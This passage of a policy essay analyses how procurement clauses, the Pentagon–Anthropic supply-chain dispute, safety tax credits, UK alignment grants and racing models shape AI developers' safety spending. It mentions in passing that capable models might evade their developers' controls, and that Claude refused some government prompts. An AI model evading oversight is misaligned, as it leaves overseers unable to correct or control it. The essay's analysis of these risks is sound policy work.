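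The human oversight duty comes closer to safety in the sense used here. When a model works through several steps, such as searching for documents or using other software, the supplier must let officials see a summary of the recorded steps. Tools that show these steps would help any customer catch a model doing something it shouldn't, so a developer that builds them for the government will probably sell them to everyone. The clause doesn't require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning, which nobody can yet reliably provide.

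Of these requirements, only the government's right to test for safety could affect the underlying model. Its effect depends on what happens after a bad result. The government can suspend use of a model at any time, but there is no published pass mark, so developers cannot know how much safety work would be enough. Under the March draft, the government could also keep its test questions and methods secret. Secrecy stops developers from training their models to pass the tests, but it also leaves honest suppliers unsure whether their models will pass, which weakens their reason to spend more on safety.

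### From rights and safety to neutrality

GSA's requirement for factual answers comes from the White House budget office, which tells agencies how to make purchases. In an October 2024 memo under President Biden, the office focused on AI that could affect people's rights or safety and told agencies to manage those risks through their contracts. The Trump administration replaced the memo in April 2025 with guidance that gave more weight to competition, the use of government data and the ownership of intellectual property.

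Federal News Network reports that a further memo, dated December 11, 2025, carries out the presidential order Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government and gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Models must answer factual questions truthfully, admit uncertainty and stay politically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

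Truthfulness and safety overlap, since a model that admits it doesn't know the right dose of a medicine is safer than one that guesses. But customers already want truthful answers, so developers have a commercial reason to work on truthfulness. A model could also satisfy the memo completely and still give a terrorist accurate, politically neutral instructions for an attack.

The memo's documentation requirements may do more for safety. Agencies have to ask suppliers for their acceptable use policies and enough information about the model to judge how they manage risk, but should not demand the model's parameters or other sensitive technical data. Documenting this takes little effort for a developer that already manages its risks and could embarrass one that doesn't, if someone at the agency can recognize a good answer. Jose Arrieta, a former federal technology executive quoted by Federal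 News Network, asks how agencies will audit models if they have no explicit policy for doing so.

GSA later softened the neutrality requirement. Suppliers must now make "reasonable efforts" to design a model that puts accuracy and objectivity first, and the clause no longer bans partisan judgements. The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content", FedScoop reports.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

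American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how these two prohibitions led to the dispute.

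In the autumn of 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On February 24, Hegseth gave the company three days to drop them. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security by designating it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

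Anthropic refused. On February 27, the president ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. In early March, the department formally designated the company a risk under two laws.

As part of Anthropic's case, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible, so the word "lawful" offered too little protection. He accepted that the government makes military decisions and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

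The department argued that a company shouldn't have a veto over lawful military operations. A commander who depends on a model needs to know that it will work, and an official memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues more moderately that a supplier may criticise the government and decline its business, but creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of a system that a mission depends on.

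I find the general argument stronger than the evidence for this designation. The usage policy was only a contract term, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce it. The company couldn't see the department's prompts and couldn't alter or shut down a model after delivery. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. On March 4, the day Anthropic received notice of its designation, the official who had written the memo emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

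The courts have disagreed. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She also found that the company didn't meet the first law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which refers to sabotage by an adversary.

The second law has a broader definition, and on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under it by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The department needed only a reasonable fear that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks that the department considered necessary and authorised by contract, and didn't have to show bad intent.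 Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the government opposed the request on November 18, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Such requests seldom succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take this one because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The full court had not decided as of November 20. Meanwhile, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it. Other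 agencies may still buy from Anthropic. GSA suspended the company's models in February but offers them again in its November price list.

### When the buyer penalises a safeguard

A purchase condition can therefore reduce safety as well as improve it. Suppose the developer in the earlier example has a safeguard that lowers the probability of a serious accident by half a percentage point. An accident would cost the developer $5 billion and society as a whole $50 billion, so the safeguard is worth $25 million to the developer and $250 million to society. If a buyer insists that the developer remove it from all its products, the developer will do so for any contract that yields more than $25 million in profit.

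A $200 million contract at a 10% margin earns a developer $20 million, so the developer wouldn't accept terms that cost more than that just to keep it. But if the buyer can also scare away other customers who bring in $10 million in profit, refusing would cost the developer $30 million, and it would accept terms that cost up to that amount. The threat costs the buyer nothing if it works. Anthropic refused even though it had much more at stake. It told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

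The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic's two prohibitions limited the military's use of Claude and didn't affect other customers' safeguards. They also cost almost nothing to maintain, so they hardly count as safety investment. Their connection with spending is indirect, through the incentive to run tests. Anthropic said it prohibited use in autonomous weapons partly because of how its models behaved in training and tests. If a buyer won't accept limits based on test results, the developer gains less from testing.

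The appeals court's reasoning could matter more than the two prohibitions, because the majority's reading implies that training a model to refuse some requests can help make its supplier a security risk. The majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude not to do certain things. It also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), although Anthropic had since resolved those problems. In one case, the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, and refusals built into a model protect the public most widely because they carry over into every edition.

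Competition doesn't necessarily protect safeguards either. A choice of suppliers helps a government that wants fewer restrictions as much as one that insists on safety. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised the same concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break. Even Judge Lin's ruling leaves the department free to choose any supplier.

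A unique product gives a supplier some protection. In April, while the designation was in force, White House officials and Anthropic discussed how the government could use the company's new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began to deploy it.

The dispute also makes it harder for a future government to use contracts to promote safety. If the developer in the example sees a 20% chance that the government will drop it for an unrelated reason before it earns anything, the profit needed to persuade it to meet the full safety requirement rises from $140 million to $175 million.

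### Termination and false claims

The government's simplest way to enforce its terms is to stop buying. Under the GSA clause, it can suspend a model at any time or end the contract for cause. If it ends the contract for cause, the supplier may also have to pay to remove its system, up to 25% of the value of the affected order. On a $10 million order that is at most $2.5 million, which won't deter a large developer much.

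The False Claims Act is more threatening. A company that knowingly bills the government for something that doesn't meet an essential requirement of the contract can owe three times the government's losses, plus a penalty for every false invoice. Private individuals can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. According to Mondaq, they filed 1,297 new cases in the 2025 fiscal year. At an AI company, the person who sues could be a safety researcher, who may know about a skipped test that no outside auditor would discover.

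Liability of this kind could reduce the size of the contract needed to make developers comply. In the earlier example, when an auditor caught half of all cheats and their only penalty was losing the contract, the government had to offer $280 million in profit. If the cheats who were caught also had to pay $140 million, the necessary profit would fall to $140 million, the same as with perfect audits. Since the Act triples damages, the government would have to prove losses of only about $47 million to recover $140 million.

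This threat hardly applies to safety now. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that a supplier that breaks a requirement is liable only if the requirement is material, which depends largely on whether the government would have refused to pay had it known about the breach. The budget office has declared compliance with its December memo "material to contract eligibility and payment", but that memo is about truthfulness and neutrality. It is also hard to prove that a company lied about making "reasonable efforts".

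The liability may also fall on the wrong company. Mondaq gives the example of a firm with 200 employees that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool runs on another company's model, which the firm uses under standard, non-negotiable terms. Under the March draft, the firm would have had to vouch for the developer's compliance without any practical way to check it. The September version relies more on statements from subcontractors and on existing audits, but the seller remains responsible for meeting the clause. Suing the seller does little to change the developer's safety budget.

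### A safety review before the sale

In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group behind the tax credit proposal, called for a safety review as a condition of sale. The government already reviews AI suppliers before buying from them, though mainly for security. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it could support classified projects, and the Defense Department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it.

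A safety review could build on this system if it covered the underlying model and set a standard that the model had to meet. However, a developer may replace its best model several times in 18 months, so a review that took that long would mostly approve obsolete models. If the review delayed only the government's version, the developer would lose little, but the public would be using the model before the review was finished. Delaying the commercial release as well would protect the public better, although it would cost the developer far more, especially in a race with competitors, and few government contracts would be large enough to make up for that.

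Smaller buyers have even less to offer. California issued its own order on AI purchasing in 2026, but a single state can pay for only modest requirements unless other customers adopt them too. This happened with green building standards, which some private builders adopted after Californian cities required them for city buildings. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a more limited federal idea, a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Reports would at least give buyers a record for comparing suppliers.

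Nobody seems to have measured whether any existing purchase condition has changed what an AI developer spends on safety. The GSA clause is too new, and developers don't publish safety budgets that could be compared before and after. Even with good figures, the effect would be hard to isolate because there are only a handful of leading AI developers, compared with the roughly 200 cities Simcoe and Toffel studied, and most sell to the federal government.

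## What would grants and tax credits for safety research buy?

A purchase condition rewards a developer only with the profit on what the government buys, and the largest AI companies earn very little from those sales. A research subsidy doesn't depend on sales, so the government can pay for safety work even at a company that sells it nothing. The government can give a developer a fixed sum, repay a percentage of its safety spending, or fund researchers outside the companies.

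### A fixed sum or a percentage

A $50 million grant makes the developer in the worked example richer, but it doesn't change what the next dollar of safety work costs or saves, so the company still spends $161 million on safety. Earmarking the grant for safety makes little difference, because the developer can use it for work it had already planned and cut its own contribution to $111 million.

With a tax credit that repays a fraction t of each dollar, the developer minimises

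(1 − t) · s + p₀ · L · e^(−s/k)

and its best level of spending becomes

s* = k · ln(p₀L/k) + k · ln(1/(1 − t))

Without the credit, spending is $161 million. A 25% credit adds $100 million × ln(1/0.75), or about $29 million, which brings spending to about $190 million and lowers the remaining risk from 2% to 1.5%. In this model, the percentage cut in remaining risk always equals the credit rate.

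If all safety spending qualifies, the 25% credit costs the government $47 million, of which $40 million pays for work the developer would have done anyway. The additionality (the subsidised work that would not have happened without the subsidy) is $29 million out of $190 million, or 15%. If only spending above $161 million qualifies, the developer has the same incentive to add the $29 million, and the credit costs the government $7 million.

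The last column of the table shows, for comparison, the smallest certification-contingent subsidy that would bring about the same spending.

| Credit rate | Safety spending | Remaining risk | Public cost if all spending qualifies | Public cost if only the increase qualifies | Certification-contingent subsidy for the same spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $171m | 1.8% | $17m | $1m | under $1m |
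| 25% | $190m | 1.5% | $47m | $7m | $4m |
| 50% | $230m | 1.0% | $115m | $35m | $19m |
| 75% | $300m | 0.5% | $225m | $104m | $64m |
| 90% | $391m | 0.2% | $352m | $207m | $140m |

A 90% credit is needed to raise safety spending to $391 million, the best level for society, because nine tenths of the harm falls on other people. That credit would cost $352 million. The certification-contingent subsidy is much cheaper because it covers only the developer's net loss, but, as with a purchase condition, an offer that is slightly too low achieves nothing. A credit leaves the calculation to the developer, and even a badly chosen rate raises spending somewhat.

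Real companies may respond more strongly than this hypothetical company, whose spending rises by 18% under a 25% credit. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026) reports that a 1% fall in the cost of research raises spending on it by about 1% in older studies and by 2% to 4% in recent ones. Even at the older figure, a 25% credit would raise this company's spending by about $40 million instead of $29 million. But these studies cover research in general, and they measure what companies report as research, so some of the increase may come from companies relabeling existing spending.

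### Cheaper safety for every developer

Outside researchers can help by making safety work cheaper, which lowers k in the model. At the developer's best level of spending, the remaining risk equals k/L. If a university team finds methods that cut the cost of safety work by 10%, k falls from $100 million to $90 million and the remaining risk falls from 2% to 1.8%.

A 10% credit reduces the risk by as much as the better methods do, but the government has to pay it to every developer every year, while any developer can keep using a published method for free. The developer's safety spending rises to $171 million under the credit and falls to $154 million with the better methods, so a government that judged its programmes by how much companies spend on safety would count the better methods as a failure.

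Grants to researchers outside AI companies also suit the research that a company has least reason to pay for, since its competitors would get the findings too. However, these researchers may find nothing, or nothing that developers adopt.

### The ratchet

Saving public money by paying only for increases is harder than it looks from the table, because nobody can observe what a developer would have spent without the credit. The tax authority needs a substitute, and the obvious one is last year's spending.

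Under that rule, a developer whose safety budget is growing gets 25 cents if it adds another dollar this year. Its baseline for next year is then a dollar higher, so next year it gets 25 cents less. At a discount rate of 10%, the lost 25 cents is worth 22.7 cents today, which leaves a gain of 2.3 cents. In general, the credit is worth

t · (1 − 1/(1 + r))

at the margin, where r is the discount rate. A permanent increase does no better: a company that spends an extra dollar every year from now on gets 25 cents once. In the example, a credit worth 2.3% raises safety spending by about $2 million instead of $29 million.

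Congress made this mistake with the research credit it created in 1981. The credit was 25% of a company's research spending above its average for the previous three years, so spending more in one year reduced the credit in later years. By the same arithmetic, that effect alone would have cut the credit on an extra dollar of research to about 4%. Many companies also owed too little tax to use the credit immediately. *R&D Tax Policy During the 1980s* cites a 1988 estimate by Altshuler that the average credit rate on additional research was 1.3% in 1981, or 2.3% when companies are weighted by research spending.

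The current American credit still has a weaker version of the problem. Companies can choose a 14% credit on research spending above half of their average for the past three years, which the Congressional Research Service calculates is effectively worth about 8%. The alternative is a 20% credit on spending above a different baseline, which must be at least half of the current year's research spending. Nearly all companies that use it have the minimum baseline, so they effectively get 10%. The Service concludes that these rules target new research no better than a flat credit of about 8.2% on all research would.

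GAO's *Tax Policy* (2009), a review by Congress's auditors, found that a substantial part of the research tax credit paid companies for spending they would have done anyway. In 2005, the credit cost the government $6 billion in revenue and made additional research about 7% cheaper. More than half of the money went to 549 very large corporations.

With a fixed baseline, a developer that spends more on safety now doesn't raise the baseline for its later tax credits. But a fixed baseline would soon be out of date in an industry that grows as fast as AI. If the tax authority had fixed the baseline at $161 million and the developer's ordinary safety budget then grew to $1 billion, about five sixths of that budget would count as an increase.

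### Credits for developers and their customers

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a tax credit for safety research, a second credit for people and businesses that buy safe AI, and a rule that would take tax benefits back from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. They argue that tax incentives can make safety research profitable without making other AI research unprofitable, which matters to politicians who believe they are in a race with China. Their 2025 draft also included escalating tax penalties, according to TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025), but these are not among the article's three main mechanisms.

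Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed the draft, says the research credit would cover training staff in secure design, research into making systems behave as intended, testing against malicious attacks, and work on explaining how models reach their decisions. The proposal is to start with broad categories of spending that officials can verify, then refine them, because waiting for perfect measures would favour capability research.

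The credit for buyers could involve far more money than the research credit. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel 2026) gives the example of a 10% tax credit on every token that a business buys from a certified model. Certification would test properties that customers don't fully pay for, such as resistance to attack and safeguards against misuse. In its example, a 10% credit on $1.4 billion of sales is worth $140 million, exactly what the developer needs to justify spending $391 million on safety. The developer would collect this money only to the extent that it could raise its prices or win customers from uncertified rivals. If every developer qualified, competition would pass most of the money on to customers, but each developer would still have a reason to keep its certificate, because losing it would make its product about 10% more expensive than the others.

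With a 10% credit on AI usage, the public would pay a tenth of the AI bills of every business that claimed it. Anthropic's sales run at about $68 billion a year. If half of them qualified, the credit would cost the public $3.4 billion a year on that company's sales alone. A 25% research credit on Anthropic's safety compute would cost less than $270 million a year at the early 2026 rate of spending. A usage credit also encourages people to use more AI, which increases the opportunities for accidents. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) includes incidence (who really ends up with the money) and leakage among the problems that designers of AI taxes have to solve.

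Taking back an unsafe developer's tax benefits would do little to raise its safety spending. If the developer in the example had to repay one year's $47 million credit after a serious accident, its loss would rise from $5 billion to $5.047 billion, and it would spend about $1 million more on safety. If it had to repay ten years of credits, it would spend about $9 million more. The rule is better justified as a way to fund public research and to stop a company from keeping a reward for safety that it didn't deliver.

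### The 25% credit

ARI's proposed 25% tax credit is simpler. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more on safety research than it did the year before, publish its findings except for sensitive details, and maintain a public plan for managing the risks of its models. The Treasury and the IRS would run the scheme, which would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* proposes that a developer's public plan state what the developer will do if a model crosses a danger threshold. Haykel explains that publication would spread the benefits and let outsiders judge whether the tax credit was producing meaningful research.

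Requiring developers to spend more than they did the previous year would secure much less new spending than Haykel expects. The credit avoids the severe ratchet because it isn't limited to the increase. But the developer in the example could raise its safety spending from $161 million to $190 million in the first year, add a dollar in each later year, and collect about $47 million every year. Most developers would qualify without changing their plans, because their safety budgets grow along with the rest of their spending.

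The rule would penalize uneven spending, though. Suppose the same developer added a $50 million project one year and returned to its usual budget the next. It would earn an extra $12.5 million in credit for the project, then lose the whole $47 million the following year because its spending had fallen. It would do better to stretch the project over several years or drop it. Basing the rule on a three-year average would reduce this penalty.

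Haykel's illustration also leaves it unclear how generous the credit would be. In it, a hypothetical company with $1 billion in pre-tax profit spends $40 million on qualifying research. Haykel describes a quarter of that, $10 million, as income the company could exclude from tax. At a corporate tax rate of 21%, the exclusion would save the company $2.1 million, or about 5% of what it spent. A true 25% credit would save it the full $10 million. In the worked example, the version worth 5% would add only $5 million to safety spending.

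A credit is worth even less to a company that owes no tax, and both OpenAI and Anthropic reported operating losses in the third quarter of 2026. Under current law, companies can carry unused research credits forward for up to 20 years. But if a developer has to wait five years to use a 25% credit, it is worth only about 15.5% today at a 10% discount rate. Haykel suggests the government could pay the credit in cash or let developers sell it to companies that owe tax.

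In 2025 the group set out to persuade Republicans to include the credit in that year's budget package. Axios thought Republicans would accept financial incentives more easily than new regulation. Congress has not adopted the credit. The Congressional Research Service lists four parts of the federal research credit as of February 2026, none specific to AI safety.

### Capability work under a safety label

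A tax credit for safety research encourages developers to do more of it, but gives them a stronger incentive to relabel existing work as safety research. In the example, a developer that adds $29 million of real safety work receives a $7.2 million credit. The work costs the company $3.8 million more than it saves in expected losses, so the company gains $3.4 million. If it instead reclassifies $29 million of capability work it would have done anyway, it gains the full $7.2 million.

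A company may be able to present commercial research as safety research without lying. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) finds no clear boundary between the two. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers first developed the method for safety, but it also makes models more useful. ARI's eight qualifying areas include data privacy, which business customers already demand, and human-AI collaboration, which could cover much ordinary product design.

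The figures that developers publish now would probably change too. With a 25% credit, Anthropic would forgo 25 cents for every dollar of work serving both aims that it cautiously chose not to classify as safety research.

Arbel takes the objection seriously but thinks the danger is small. He argues that developers already have all the incentive they need to invest in capabilities, so elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy into more capability research would be "economically irrational", especially given the risk to their reputations. This is a good reason to doubt that the credit would pay for extra capability research, but companies could still claim it for capability research they were going to do anyway. They would only have to record that research as safety work in their accounts, and a rational company would do so whenever the credit was worth more than the paperwork and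 the risk of an audit.

Arbel and Eyal-Cohen therefore also rely on audits. According to the summary on Arbel's website, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), their draft, suggests that the tax service could use its experience of judging research claims, require detailed documentation and draw on industry benchmarks. That experience is in deciding what counts as research, but here the tax service would have to decide what the research is for. Benchmarks are a doubtful guide because, as Arbel points out, many safety scores rise when a model becomes more capable. Narotzki reports that the two acknowledge the shortage of accepted measures and the tax authorities' lack of technical expertise.

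Requiring publication is the more promising safeguard, because a 25% credit is too little to make up for giving valuable capability research to rivals. The AI Futures Project's plan also relies on publication. But a credit tied to publication would draw money toward research papers and away from other work that reduces risk, such as defending a model against theft, monitoring customers' use and testing a product before release. Much of that work produces nothing to publish, or nothing that would be safe to publish.

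Relabelling other work as safety research wastes public money, but it doesn't necessarily weaken the incentive to do more safety work. Even after a developer has reclassified all the work it can, it still gets 25 cents for each additional dollar it spends on real safety work. But if the government caps the credit to control its cost, relabelled work can use up the allowance and leave nothing for new work.

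### The prize for speed

The other common objection is that a tax credit is trivial next to the rewards for releasing a better model first. Anthropic's safety research used less than $540 million of compute in the first half of 2026, so a 25% credit on that compute would have been worth less than $135 million. At its third-quarter rate, the company takes in $135 million in about 17 hours.

Arbel replies that the credit is meant to influence where companies put their next team of engineers or cluster of chips, not to finance companies that already have plenty of money. He believes the American tax credit for rare-disease drugs influenced pharmaceutical companies in this way. He is right that the comparison with total revenue proves little, because the credit's effect depends on how close the decision was. A 25% credit would change the decision for any safety project that would otherwise have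 returned between 75 cents and a dollar to the developer for each dollar it cost. If a developer expects the same chips to earn twice as much in capability research, a credit for a quarter of their cost won't persuade it to use them for safety.

The effect of a tax credit also depends on whether the developer is short of money or time, because the government refunds only money. In the earlier racing example, where delay doubles the price of safety work, the developer spends $92 million and leaves a 4% risk. A 25% credit lowers the full price of a dollar of safety work from $2 to $1.75, which raises spending to $105 million and reduces the risk to 3.5%. Even if the government paid the entire bill, the developer would stop at $161 million, because each further dollar of work would still cost it a dollar in delay.

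A tax credit should do most for safety work that doesn't delay a release, such as long-term research by a separate team, and least for the final tests that a company in a hurry is most likely to cut short. Rivals may also react in ways that undo the benefit. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen et al., 2023) finds that subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more careful than the others can often be harmful.

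The United States already subsidises research whether or not it concerns safety. Companies saved more than $100 billion in 2021 through the federal research deduction and credit, according to SIEPR's *Bad breaks*. Capability research can qualify for both, so a separate safety credit would be the first part of the system to favour safety research over capability research. It would need a new definition of eligible costs to cover the chips a developer buys, because the existing credit generally excludes equipment.

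### Grants in Britain

Britain has gone furthest with direct grants, nearly all to researchers outside the leading AI companies. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million, according to its *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). The fund supports research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026. By then it had also awarded its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries.

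Griffin (2026) reports in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* that the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, so about one in thirteen succeeded. The recipients work in mathematics, economics and cognitive science as well as computer science, and the funded projects include LawZero's effort to build what it calls a "Scientist AI". Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and the fund can add computing time, which academics often can't afford.

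The Alignment Project combines public and private money. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, which is a fifth of the total and less than two hours of its revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are among the other backers. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI says it contributed because outsiders can explore ideas that don't fit any one company's plans. It also says it has no influence over who gets the money.

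In February the government expected to open a second round in the summer, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. The institute plans other academic grants, and has also made 20 smaller awards of up to £200,000 each for protecting critical infrastructure and other systems society depends on (*Strengthening AI Resilience*). Developers can't plan around money that may not be there next year, and neither can universities that want to hire permanent teams. A tax credit written into law for ten years would be more predictable.

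The larger British programme is Safeguarded AI, which has £59 million from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research. In April 2025 ARIA said the programme aimed to develop the safety standards needed for transformational AI. It funded mathematicians and computer scientists to create formal languages for describing the world and a system's safety requirements, so that a computer could check a proof that the system meets those requirements. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists recipients including teams at Oxford, Edinburgh and University College London, a few independent researchers, and the nonprofit ALTER. Several projects have finished.

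The programme has since changed direction, and its stated aim is now to show that groups of AI agents can model and verify critical computer systems and the machinery they control. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the change to the rapid progress of the most capable models and says that it did not affect the mathematicians' contracts. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists a plan to give £18 million to a single machine-learning team. The change apparently led ARIA to cancel that plan, but the only account of the cancellation comes from Longterm Wiki, a weak source.

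The latest call offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team for cybersecurity products that AI systems will verify and specialist attackers will try to break, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Such products could help society withstand attacks that use AI, but they may do little to make the leading models safer, so the change moves the money some distance from its original purpose. Being able to redirect funding is still useful in a field where a five-year plan can be obsolete within a year, and a tax credit with categories fixed in law wouldn't allow it.

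Neither programme appears to have published an evaluation of its effects, and the first Alignment Project grants are less than a year old. As a rough estimate from the model, if the programmes' findings made safety work 1% cheaper, the remaining risk at a developer like the one in the example would fall from 2% to 1.98%, and society's expected harm would fall by about $10 million. The Alignment Project's £27 million (roughly $35 million) would then pay for itself if four such developers each used the findings once. Evaluators could check for this effect by finding out which methods the developers adopted and what they would have used otherwise.

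## What do subsidies do when developers are racing?

The calculations so far have considered only the government and one developer, and have represented the race only as a higher price for safety work. But if the government subsidizes one company, that company's rivals will respond, and their response can undo the benefit. To find out when this happens, economists have to model several developers at once, as Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager did in 2023.

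### A race between two developers

In their model, each developer buys computing power at a price r per unit and divides it between performance (how capable its system is) and safety. The system's performance is

p = B · X_p^β

where X_p is the computing power that goes into performance, B is how productive the developer is, and β is how quickly performance grows with computing power. If β is 0.5, it takes four times the computing power to double performance. The system's safety is

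s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ)

where X_s, A and α play the same roles for safety. The exponent θ measures the safety-performance trade-off, the degree to which a more capable system costs more to make equally safe. If θ is zero, a capable system is as easy to make safe as a weak one. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the developer spends more on safety. θ could even be negative in a market where only safe products sell, which may be true of self-driving cars.

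In the model, a developer's safety, s, is its odds of avoiding a disaster. A developer with s = 19 avoids a disaster 19 times for every time it causes one, so its risk is 5%.

A developer's chance of winning the race, q, is its share of all the developers' performance. If its system performs twice as well as its only rival's, it wins two times in three. The winner gets a prize worth 1, but only if nobody causes a disaster. A disaster costs every developer d, whoever causes it. If σ is the probability that all of them avoid one, each developer tries to maximise

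σ · q − (1 − σ) · d − r · (X_s + X_p)

Jensen and colleagues couldn't solve this with a formula, so they used a computer to search for equilibria, in which no developer would gain by changing its own plan. They tested each of their claims on many combinations of inputs but didn't prove them mathematically. The evidence for the inputs is also uneven. Many experiments show performance growing with computing power in roughly this way, but far fewer have measured safety.

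### Cheaper computing power for everyone

Suppose the government makes computing power cheaper for all developers, whatever they use it for. The effect depends on whether safety can keep up with performance. Putting the formula for performance into the formula for safety gives

s = (A / B^θ) · X_s^α · X_p^(−θβ)

If a developer multiplies both of its inputs by c, its safety is multiplied by c^(α − θβ). Safety therefore falls as the developer grows whenever θβ is larger than α, or

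θ > α/β

If α = β = 0.5, the threshold α/β is 1. Doubling both inputs then multiplies the odds of safety by 2^(−0.25), or 0.84, if θ is 1.5, and by 2^0.25, or 1.19, if θ is 0.5. Jensen and colleagues find that the same threshold applies in a race between identical developers, where cheaper computing power lowers safety if θ is above α/β and raises it if θ is below.

Developers can also change the balance between safety and performance, so they won't simply double the computing power they use for each. Suppose each of two developers would lose as much from a disaster as the prize is worth, and A is set so that each has a 5% risk at the original price. The chance that at least one causes a disaster is then 9.8%. If the price of computing power halves and θ is 1.5, both developers use about 2.1 times as much computing power for safety and 1.9 times as much for performance, and the total risk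 rises to 10.5%. If θ is 0.5, the total risk falls to 8.8%. The threshold determines whether the risk rises or falls, but the developers' adjustments keep the change small in both cases.

Nobody has measured θ for the most capable AI systems. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Bai and others in which language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grew. That result is encouraging for everyday harms, but it offers little evidence about dangers that appear only in much stronger models, such as the ability to evade their developers' controls. For those dangers, θ could be well above 1.

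The value of θ matters in practice because America's existing tax breaks for research work roughly like the model's general subsidy.

### Subsidising one developer

A government might instead subsidise a single company, perhaps one it trusts. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government likes. The others can no longer compete, so the favoured developer doesn't have to worry about performance and can spend its cheap computing power on safety.

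A smaller subsidy can do the opposite. The table continues the example with θ = 1.5. Developer 1 always pays full price.

| Price that developer 2 pays | Its chance of winning | Risk from developer 1 | Risk from developer 2 | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full price | 50% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 9.8% |
| Half | 57% | 5.1% | 5.2% | 10.0% |
| One eighth | 70% | 4.8% | 5.1% | 9.7% |
| One five-hundredth | 90% | 3.0% | 2.9% | about 6% |

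When the government pays half of developer 2's computing bill, developer 2 builds a more capable system, which is harder to make safe, and its rival gives up a little safety to keep pace. The government has to pay seven eighths of the bill just to bring the total risk back to where it started, and 99.8% to cut the risk to 6%.

Even this depends on developers wanting performance only to win the prize. If they also value reaching advanced AI sooner for its own sake, a company with no serious rival will still put some of its subsidy into speed. Jensen and colleagues note that their result for very large subsidies then no longer strictly holds.

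If θ is high and the government can afford only a modest subsidy, it might consider giving it to the most productive developer. This is better than subsidising a laggard because it widens the leader's lead and relieves some of the pressure to cut corners, whereas a subsidised laggard would catch up and make the race closer. When θ is low, both developers are willing to invest in safety, and the main danger is that the weaker one falls so far behind that it takes risks to recover. Giving the subsidy to the weaker developer then does less harm, or more good. At the highest values of θ that Jensen and colleagues plot, the safest policy is to subsidise nobody.

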